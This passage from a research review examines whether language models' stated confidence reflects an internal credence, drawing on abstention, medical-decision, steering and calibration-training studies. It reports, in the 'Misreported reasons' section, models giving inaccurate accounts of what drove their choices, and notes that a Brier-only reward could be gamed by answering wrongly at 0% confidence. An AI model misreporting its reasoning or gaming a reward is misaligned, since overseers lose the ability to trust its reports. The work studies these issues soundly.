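Most of these results concern token probabilities, but the models also rated their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty.

Randomness in sampling can't explain much of this mismatch, because the researchers read the token probabilities directly and used greedy decoding for every model except DeepSeek. On 18% of the questions, though, GPT-4o's preferred answer changed once it could abstain, so its earlier confidence didn't apply to the answer it now preferred.

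### Readiness to commit or a mistaken credence?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* studies the ratings in an experiment with two steps. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, using a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer, but not the rating, and decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The experiments covered four non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. The questions ranged from SimpleQA to *Humanity's Last Exam*.

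Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. The paper concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses *readiness to commit*, the model's disposition to stand behind an answer.

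The gap alone doesn't support this conclusion, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the model with credences of 90% and 60% reports them without noise and commits to an answer only when its credence is 90%. Its stated confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right. The gap is therefore 0.30 even though the credences are perfectly calibrated and accurately reported.

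A second test used only the part of the stated confidence that token probability couldn't predict. In the non-reasoning models, this part predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). So part of these models' stated confidence influences or accompanies the decision but isn't evidence that the answer is right.

That something could be readiness to commit, but it could also be error in a credence. Let the credence in answer $i$ be

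$$c_i = t_i + m_i$$

where $t_i$ is what the evidence supports and $m_i$ is a mistake that differs from question to question. If the model reports $c_i$ and also acts on it, removing $t_i$ from the report leaves $m_i$. A positive mistake makes the model more likely to commit without making the answer more likely to be right, which is the pattern in the data. The test does count against a simpler view, that the model takes the evidence in its token probabilities and adds the same bias to every answer. Subtracting the evidence would then leave only a constant, which can't predict anything.

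The activations of Gemma 4 are also inconclusive. Just after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, one probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The first probe's readings fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. Two clusters fit a readiness to commit better than a graded level of confidence, but training a probe to separate two groups also tends to produce two clusters.

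Steering in this experiment gives better causal evidence than the earlier steering of Gemma 3, because the direction came from confidence ratings collected before abstaining was mentioned and excluded whatever those ratings shared with token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway. So a state associated with the stated number can influence whether the model abstains, as both readings predict.

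Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 3 points to 19 should leave a credence of 0.90 unchanged but end the model's readiness to answer, so the stated confidence should fall if it reflects readiness rather than credence. The experiment didn't test this, because it collected every rating before the model was told that it could abstain. Until someone does, a mistaken credence explains the results about as well as readiness to answer.

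Sampling is unlikely to have produced the gap. The non-reasoning models used greedy decoding throughout. The reasoning models sampled their traces, but the rating and decision calls included the same trace, so a difference between traces couldn't make the rating and the decision disagree. Any remaining noise in the ratings would make them worse at predicting both the decision and correctness.

### Do stated probabilities fit medical decisions?

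A stricter test asks whether a reasonable agent that believed the stated probabilities could have made the model's choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set out two conditions:

- Once we know the stated probability, the choice should tell us nothing more about the truth. If it does, the model used information in choosing that it left out of its report.
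- As the stated probability of a disease rises, the choices should move towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient has it.

Yamin and colleagues proved that, when both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could behave exactly as the model did. Such an agent leans towards actions with higher expected value but may choose partly at random. The researchers don't need to know how much the agent dislikes a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that picked both its reports and its actions at random would meet the first.

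The study tested four models on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. Each task used 200 patient descriptions, each repeated five times. Each model gave a probability in one context and made a decision in another, where it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the patient's true state from the stated probability alone, then from both the probability and the choice. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the average squared error, and how much repeated reports about one patient typically varied.

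| Model | Reduction in error | Standard deviation of reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 8.9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 11.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 9.1 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 9.7 points |

Random variation in the reports could produce reductions of this size even in a perfectly consistent agent. In the example with credences of 90% and 60%, the model may state a confidence of 90% when it holds either credence. Among the answers with that stated confidence, those the model chose to give are right 90% of the time, and those it withheld would have been right 60% of the time. The choice therefore shows which credence the model held. Using the choice along with the stated confidence to predict whether an answer is right reduces the squared error from 0.179 to 0.165, or by 8%. The reports in this example have a standard deviation of 12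 points, not much more than in the real models.

Averaging the five reports for each patient would have reduced this problem, but Yamin and colleagues appear to have analysed each repetition separately. Sampling may therefore explain much of the failures of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Llama's larger failure is harder to explain this way, because its reports were no noisier than the others'. Its probabilities also changed by about 22 points when the prompt specified scoring by squared error, compared with 7 to 11 points for the other models.

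The researchers also tried correcting the stated probabilities for miscalibration, and the models still failed. We would expect this if noise is the cause, because a correction can turn every "90%" into "84%" but can't separate out the reports that came from a credence of 60%.

The models did better on the second condition. Their choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and in six more the data were compatible with a weaker version of the condition. The only clear violation was Llama's on fever.

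### One degree of belief behind 16 replies

A researcher can treat one stated number as a noisy measurement of a model's belief rather than as the belief itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single inferred degree of belief could predict how a model responds to many different prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

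Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a probability and two for a category such as "Somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in three forms that should lead to the same choice. For example, one prompt said to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, another said that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test, and a third offered a bet that won 2 points or lost 1.

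Smolin and Wilder gave each case a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They required the stated probability to equal $z$ on average, with random scatter around it. For each decision $j$, the chance of acting had to rise with $z$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how cautious and how consistent the model is on that prompt, and are the same for every case. The 16 replies also had to be independent once $z$ was fixed, so $z$ had to account for everything that linked them. These requirements matter because with enough freedom, one number could encode any set of replies.

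To test the idea, the researchers inferred $z$ for new cases from one group of replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Allowing two hidden numbers per case didn't improve the predictions. The predictions also remained accurate for forms of decision and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the constants.

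In the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies together. It was much less predictive in weaker models, which were also more affected by how a decision was presented. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched decisions close to the thresholds it was instructed to use.

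The replies were all sampled at a temperature of 1, but the method allows for scatter in both the numbers and the choices, so an unusual one doesn't count as a contradiction. Smolin and Wilder also checked Yamin and colleagues' first condition, using the inferred belief in place of a single report. Violations were small for capable models, below 5% on a relative scale. This supports the suspicion that noisy reports caused part of the earlier failures, although the models and tasks differ, and the inferred belief had an advantage because the decision itself was used to infer it.

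Another experiment measured how much of the noise came from reasoning. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area, and gave five probabilities after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities for a case. The true share is probably higher, because the probability prompt told the models to reason again before writing the number. Replies that followed the same piece of reasoning also generally predicted each other better than replies that followed different pieces.

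### Can the words themselves change the choice?

A model's choice might also match its stated confidence because the statement, once written, influences the choice. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models that could either answer a question or call a tool for help. At the end of each reasoning trace, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let the model continue.

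Researchers wrote sentences expressing doubt or confidence and added them to identical traces. The sentence of doubt increased tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the sentence of confidence. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Because the traces differed only in the added sentence, its wording caused the change. Most of the experiments used greedy decoding, but the effect had the same direction in every check that used sampling.

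The models did not use the sentences selectively. Ideally, a model would respond to doubt by using the tool on questions it couldn't answer alone, and would ignore the doubt on the others. Only 42% of the changes in behaviour matched what the model could do unaided, about 2 points better than random selection. A model that writes "60%" and then asks for help may therefore be responding to its own text. The abstention and medical studies avoid this problem by collecting the stated confidence and the choice in separate calls.

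### Misreported reasons

Models can also choose consistently while being wrong about what drives their choices. In Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models chose between two options, each graded on four attributes. In one theme, the options were drugs graded on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. After choosing, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

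From each model's choices on 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems, but the model named the most influential attribute only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes had nearly equal influence. When one attribute had much more influence than the next, a similar comparison found disagreement in only 11% of cases.

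Freedman and Toni checked the mismatches by removing attributes from the problem. Removing the attribute their estimates picked out changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The estimated weights were therefore a better guide to the choice than the model's own account.

Sampling doesn't explain the mismatch. The researchers sampled each prompt three times and varied the order of the options and attributes. The attribute named most often across these variations matched the estimated one only 57% of the time, no better than single replies did. If random errors were the main problem, taking the most common reply should have helped. These results concern reasons, not probabilities, but they show that a model's choices can follow a stable pattern that its reports describe poorly.

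### Behaviourist and mentalist credences

The behaviourist reading treats a credence as a summary of choices. On that reading, Smolin and Wilder's results are close to direct evidence that capable models have credences in the three areas they tested. Smolin and Wilder link this to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as rational and as having that belief. Their evidence is weaker than Savage's theorem would require, because they allow random choices and don't test all of his rules of consistency. The evidence also fits the idea that a model forms its credence as it reasons.

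A mentalist's view requires a state inside the model that causes both the stated number and the choice. Good predictions from $z$ don't show that such a state exists, because an observer calculates $z$. All 16 prompts about a patient contained the same medical details, so a model could produce related replies by assessing those details afresh each time, without consulting a stored degree of belief.

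The Gemma 4 steering experiment comes closer, because it changed the model's choices by steering along a direction derived from stated confidence. But a general state of caution could also lower the stated number and increase abstention without changing how likely the model takes its answer to be. If the steered state is a credence, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.70 should make the model abstain when a wrong answer loses 3 points but still answer when it loses only 1. The experiment changed how often the model abstained, but it didn't vary the penalty or check whether the stated number moved by a matching amount.

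## Can training make stated confidence match an internal state?

If a model's stated confidence poorly reflects its internal states, developers might be able to improve the match through training. They usually have the model answer a question and state its confidence, check the answer, and score the stated confidence against the result. They then adjust the model to make higher-scoring confidence statements more likely.

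### The Brier score

The most common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if its answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of $c$ in an answer and states $r$. Judging by that credence, the forecaster should expect a score of

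$$c(1-r)^2 + (1-c)r^2 = c(1-c) + (r-c)^2$$

The stated number affects only the last term, which is zero when $r = c$, so stating the credence gives the best expected score. Lower scores are better, and with a credence of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Without squaring, the score would reward exaggeration, because stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30. Statisticians call a score a *proper scoring rule* if stating the true credence gives the best expected result.

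This result concerns a forecaster who chooses numbers based on a credence. Training adjusts a model's numbers based on actual outcomes, not the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in answers that are right 60% of the time. Stating 95% scores 0.36 on average and stating 60% scores 0.24 (lower is better), so training pushes the number towards 60%. Unless the credence also falls, this makes the stated confidence better calibrated but less faithful to the credence.

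### The cost of a random report

The Brier score also penalises sampling noise. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, meaning the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart. Let the report $r$ be a random draw that is independent of the outcome, with an average of $\bar r$. The gap between report and outcome is the sum of $(r - \bar r)$, $(\bar r - p)$ and $(p - \text{outcome})$. When we square this sum and average it, the cross terms vanish, leaving

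$$\text{expected score} = p(1-p) + (\bar r - p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The three terms are the unavoidable uncertainty about the answer, the squared bias and the noise. If $p$ is 0.7, a model that always states 70% scores 0.21. A model that states 50% or 90% at random has the right average but scores 0.25. A model that always states 90% also scores 0.25, so in this case the noise raises the score as much as a constant bias of 20 percentage points.

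Suppose that 85% of answers like the one in the Fight Club example are right. The unavoidable part of the score is then 0.128, the bias adds 0.007 and the noise adds 0.003. Training can lower the score by reducing either the bias or the noise, but it can lower it more by reducing the bias.

The formula changes for models that reason first, because the stated confidence and the correctness of the answer can both depend on the reasoning trace. In the earlier example, 70% of traces led to a stated confidence of 95% and 30% led to 60%. If those answers are right 95% and 60% of the time, the model's Brier score is 0.105, compared with 0.131 if it always stated the average of 84.5%. A Brier reward therefore discourages random variation in the final number but preserves differences in confidence between traces when they match differences in accuracy.

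### Training the whole report distribution

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier score to every number the model might have stated. Their method reads the probability $q_i$ of each possible number $i$ from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is 100 for percentages, and computes

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the Fight Club distribution, this penalty is 0.007 if the answer is right and 0.873 if it is wrong. It is the average Brier score over the report distribution, calculated without drawing a sample.

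Li and colleagues proved that the average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $p$, the chance of being right. The average weights each number's penalty by that number's probability, so moving probability to the number with the smallest penalty lowers it. If $p$ is 0.667, the ideal model writes "67%" every time. Sampling would then make no difference to the stated confidence, and Keeling and Street's premise that the draw could have come out differently would be false. The stated number would still match the chance of being right, which need not equal a credence.

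Llama 3.1 8B trained on 2,000 questions, which took four minutes of computation. Its ECE on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Averaged over that set and four others it hadn't trained on, its ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and its AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, with its ECE on HotpotQA falling from 0.631 to 0.421. The tests used greedy decoding, so they don't show how much the models' actual distributions of stated confidence narrowed.

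### Rewarding calibration in reasoning models

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many replies, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. Reasoning models often learn this way, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded right answer.

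Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from this reward:

$$R = y - (r - y)^2$$

The first term, the reward for correctness, is needed because a model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that states its true chance of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would not guarantee this. With the same reward for correctness, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, would earn −0.23 on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

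Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary evidence removed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, including versions in which a separate classifier or a probe supplied the confidence. The other tasks in the table are six question sets on different subjects.

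| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness training, stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness training, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness training, probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Calibration training, stated number | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration training reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the calibrated model still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained for correctness reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

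To test whether the stated confidence was stable, the researchers kept an answer fixed and sampled several analyses of it. The confidence usually varied little, and averaging it improved the Brier score only modestly, as we would expect if little noise remained after training. Confidences in conflicting answers to the same question added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but their sum often exceeded 1 on other tasks.

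The same reward has been less effective elsewhere. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) used it to train three models from the Llama and Qwen families, which had an average ECE of 0.28–0.32 on multiple-choice questions. Having the models list the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1 lowered this to 0.15–0.29. On open-ended questions, it lowered ECE from 0.23–0.30 to below 0.10. The reward was essentially the same, so the form of the report affects how well a model learns to state its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes a different approach and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

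### Changes inside a trained model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for changes in the network after similar training. Their reward was $2r - r^2$ for a right answer and $-r^2$ for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' formula multiplied out. In their main test, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. In the paper's other evaluations, ECE after training ranged from 0.036 to 0.133.

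Much of the improvement came from stating lower confidence. The average fell from 87% to 40%, and a model can lower its average without learning anything about individual questions. But the stated numbers also became more informative. When the researchers sampled several replies to each question, the correlation between average confidence and the share of right answers rose from 0.31 to 0.56.

The average standard deviation of confidence within a question fell from 12.1 points to 6.2. Halving the standard deviation cuts the noise term in the Brier score to about a quarter, which fits the derivation. This standard deviation combines variation between traces with variation in the final number, so the drop doesn't show which of them shrank.

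To locate the changes, Guo and colleagues compared the token probabilities of the original and trained models at each point in a reply. The probabilities of the confidence digits changed a lot, while those of a typical reasoning token hardly changed. They also measured how similarly the two models' activations at the confidence digit arranged different cases. The similarity was close to 1, meaning nearly the same arrangement, in every layer. When they instead trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, the later layers became steadily less similar, so the measure can detect larger changes.

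They conclude that calibration training sharpens a confidence-related structure the model already had. The results fit that conclusion, but the structure might only reflect how obscure a topic is, as with the swaps in Gemma. If so, training could teach the model to state low confidence on obscure topics without rearranging the activations.

Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at single tokens. Replacing the activation at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning had a larger effect. This suggests that the stated confidence depends on information spread across the reasoning, though they treat the result as tentative because they replaced the activation at only one token at a time. They don't claim to have shown that the stated confidence is the model's own probability of being right.

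### Teaching a model its own success rate

Another way to train confidence is to sample a model's answers repeatedly and teach it to state a confidence based on them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Its target confidence for a question ranged from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. Because the target depended on how many answers were right, not just on how much they agreed, computing it required an answer key.

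The plan filtered out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so that the model wouldn't learn from wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. After training, the model gave its highest rating even more often than before, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Under the registered rules, this result meant the project had failed and should stop.

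The filter had removed almost every example of low confidence, so the model could match the targets well by writing "95%" for every question. In an unplanned follow-up, the researcher trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on the targets being informative.

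The rescued model almost always stated one of two confidence levels. On 1,000 new questions, it stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77% were right. It was therefore much better at ranking answers than at stating their chance of being right. Accuracy fell again, by 7.5 points. The result comes from a single training run.

The training method may help explain the two numbers. It rewarded the model for predicting the target's exact tokens, not for getting close to the target. Suppose that, for questions the model can't tell apart, 70% have a target of 95% and 30% have a target of 5%. A model trained to predict tokens should learn to write "95%" with probability 0.7 and "5%" with probability 0.3, and greedy decoding would always give 95%. Writing the average, 68%, every time would give a better expected Brier score. So training on correct targets can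 leave a model's reports highly random if the penalty ignores the distance between numbers.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had more success using similar targets on school mathematics. They trained Llama 3.2 3B only on the confidence stated at the end of each reply. Its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057, its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and its accuracy rose slightly. ECE also improved on two sets of questions the model hadn't been trained on.

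A control model trained on random confidence labels had an expected calibration error (ECE) of roughly 0.11, only about 0.05 higher than the properly trained model. So about two-thirds of the fall in ECE didn't require labels with any information about the question. The properly trained model also began to check its work more, especially in replies that ended with low confidence. One internal state of doubt might cause both the checking and the low confidence. But the model states its confidence after the solution, so it could also have learned that long, hesitant solutions are often wrong.

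### The imitation objection

As the geography and law example showed, a model could be calibrated without having any credence if it had learned from its training text which confidence levels go with which questions, in effect copying a calibrated speaker.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They considered whether the model was just copying human confidence, but thought this was unlikely to explain their results. GPT-3 was much worse at multiplication than people are, so copying them would have made it badly overconfident.

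Calibration training can teach a model to imitate its training targets instead of people's statements of confidence. Lin and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem and used that figure as the target confidence for every problem of that type. GPT-3 could therefore learn to state the success rate for each type. A simple sum could get a low target because most sums of its type were hard. Lin and colleagues also suspected that the model would state only numbers it had seen as targets.

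"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" tests whether GPT-3 can learn more than a table of confidence levels for different types of problem. GPT-3 was trained to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested on other kinds. Some of the test problems had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. GPT-3 typically got 65% of these right, compared with 21% of the training problems. Its stated confidence on them had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for always stating the one confidence level that best fit the training data. On multiplication and division, however, the two scores were practically equal.

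Lin and colleagues then built a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3 did clearly better than this model on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.177. On the problems with several right answers it was barely ahead, at 0.290 against 0.297. These results rule out that set of shortcuts on one of the two tests, but a network could use many subtler ones.

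"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" draws its best evidence for a pre-existing signal from an experiment without training. With 50 examples of problems, answers and confidences in its prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after training on thousands. Fifty examples seem too few to teach a new way of judging arithmetic, so GPT-3 probably already had features that were useful for predicting its errors. Those features could still represent the difficulty of a problem rather than a degree of belief in an answer.

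### Telling imitation from readout

Good scores on new questions can't show whether a model's stated confidence matches an internal state, because another model with no access to its internal states can also predict its errors. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over five datasets, Llama's ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own (ECE of 0.097 versus 0.164) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.628 versus 0.595). Llama had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so its ratings must have come from the text and from what Llama itself had learned.

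Llama also did fairly well on its own without seeing an answer. Its AUROC was 0.643 when it stated its confidence before answering and 0.674 when it did so afterwards, so about four-fifths of its advantage over chance was available from the question alone. This is consistent with Llama judging how difficult the question is, although a network may also work out part of an answer before writing it.

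A better test would compare a model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question, because a rule based on the question alone would give both the same confidence. The test would also need an outside model to judge the same text, since a wrong answer may look odd to any reader. If the trained model consistently judged its own answers better than equally capable outside models with the same training did, it would probably be using information that isn't in the text.

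Researchers could also change a model's knowledge after its calibration training. Suppose a model has learned to state low confidence about obscure operas. They could then train it on who wrote 50 of them, without giving it any new confidence labels. If its stated confidence rose for those 50 and stayed low for the others, an internal state that tracks how well the model has learned each answer could explain the change, but a learned rule about operas could not.

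### Could training build the missing link?

A natural reply to Keeling and Street is that training can create the mechanism they found missing. The model in the earlier example has two internal states, nearly sure and doubtful, and we can assume that both initially lead to the same distribution of reports. The states are equally common, and answers are right 95% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. If the model states the same number in both, the best choice is 77.5%, which gives a Brier score of 0.174. Stating 95% in the first state and 60% in the second gives 0.144. Lower Brier scores are better, so a reward based on them favours linking the stated number to the internal state.

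Reinforcement learning can use random variation in replies to link a model's stated confidence to its internal state. In the doubtful state, replies of "60%" receive more reward on average than replies of "95%", so training makes them more likely in that state. The reverse happens in the nearly sure state. Sampling helps because if the model always wrote "95%", there would be no better reply to reinforce in the doubtful state.

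Results from Damani and colleagues give some support for a link between stated confidence and an internal state. When their calibrated model moved from HotpotQA to other tasks, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, but its AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. The separate classifier's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. A likely explanation is that the calibrated model's stated confidence depends on a signal that still ranks answers on unfamiliar tasks, even though a given level of the signal no longer corresponds to the same success rate. ConfTuner's training also carried over from percentages to the words "high", "medium" and "low", which suggests that the model learned more than which digits to write.

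However, the reward doesn't depend on what the internal state represents. If the two states in the example represented familiar and unfamiliar topics, and the success rates were the same, training would produce the same link between state and stated confidence. Training can therefore make the stated number track an internal state without making that state a credence.

A model's stated confidence could depend on a real credence and still misstate it. Training could teach the overconfident model, with its credence of 0.95, to write "60%" whenever it has that credence. Training could instead lower the credence itself, and the model's choices could help show which has happened.

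Existing tests of behaviour don't show whether training changed the model's internal state or only the confidence it states. Li and colleagues found that their trained model was better at correcting its answers, but they had prompted it to revise any answer with a stated confidence below 50%, so the written number could have produced the improvement by itself. A more informative test would let the model answer or abstain, before and after training, in a separate call that doesn't mention confidence. If training had changed only the number, the model would keep answering the questions it used to be overconfident about.

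## What evidence would show that stated confidence tracks a credence?

Chance, the wording of the prompt, clues in the text and learned imitation can all produce stated numbers that look well informed. Anyone who claims that stated confidence tracks a credence needs evidence against each of these explanations.

### Five tests

| Test | What the stated confidence should do | Explanation it excludes |
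|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Differ more between questions than between repeated replies to one question | Chance |
| Stability | Rank answers the same way under different wordings and scales | Effects of the prompt |
| Causal dependence | Change when researchers change one specific internal state, but not when they make an equally large change elsewhere | Coincidence |
| Outside observer | Match the state better than the guesses of another model that reads the same text | Inference from public clues |
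| New material | Pass the other tests on subjects and formats that were absent from training | Learned imitation |

A model that writes "95%" every time is perfectly consistent, so the first two tests have to look at differences between answers. The repeatability ratio does this for repeated replies. For different ways of asking, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* set a target before collecting data, a correlation of at least 0.6 between any two. One way of asking let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 2 points for a wrong one. The choice correlated at −0.07 with confidence stated as a number and 0.25 with confidence stated as a label. A model trying to maximize its expected score should answer whenever its credence is above two-thirds, but these small Qwen2.5 models passed 27% of the time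 when they stated 90% or more.

Causal dependence matters most, because tracking means that changes in the credence cause changes in the stated confidence. Failing the observer test is weaker evidence against tracking, because a report that others can predict may still come from a credence. For example, a stranger can guess that an educated adult is sure Paris is in France, but the adult may still be reporting a credence.

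### Criteria for the internal state

The tests need a candidate for the credence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed the four criteria for belief-like states that Mendozza and Søgaard later applied. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the representation should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true. If it comes in degrees, it should do well on a proper scoring rule. This applies only to questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs, so a model can still have false beliefs elsewhere.
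- *Coherence*: "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a denial should get the opposite one.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading the representation should work for the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the representation should guide what the model does. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper.

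No single criterion is enough. Some early probes classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. The probes had relied on a feature that matched truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

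All four criteria concern the model's internal state. Researchers can also check whether its reports are accurate and coherent, but passing those checks doesn't show what produced the reports. The use criterion comes closest to connecting the internal state with the reports, since a stated number is one of the outputs a belief might influence. But a state could guide a model's choices and meet all four criteria while the model wrote "95%" after every answer. Stated confidence tracks a credence only if the stated number also depends on that state.

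Herrmann and Levinstein examined models' internals partly because they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. A model can't collect winnings from a bet, and the prospect of money might not affect its choices. The later decision tests weaken this argument, since capable models respond systematically to points and penalties in a prompt.

### Do the probabilities obey the axioms?

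Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1, using 160 cases with three possible labels each. In some cases, for example, the labels were that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They asked in separate prompts whether a label applied and whether it did not. They compared the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial system that answers such questions with a probability instead of text.

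| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 away |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 66.5% |

The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its denial should add up to 1. Qwen's stated probabilities usually passed this test because 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. But its failures were large, and in 47 of 480 pairs it gave both the statement and its denial a probability above one half. Its first-token probabilities had the opposite fault and were below one half for both in 196 pairs.

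Sampling makes even a coherent model look somewhat incoherent. If two stated numbers that should sum to 100% each have an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation $s$, their sum will miss 100% by $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. In the Fight Club example, $s$ is 5.3 points, so the average miss would be 6 points. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated that noise alone would produce a gap of 0.013, about a fifth of the gap they found. They collected Qwen's stated probabilities only once, so the contribution of noise to its gap of 0.122 is unknown.

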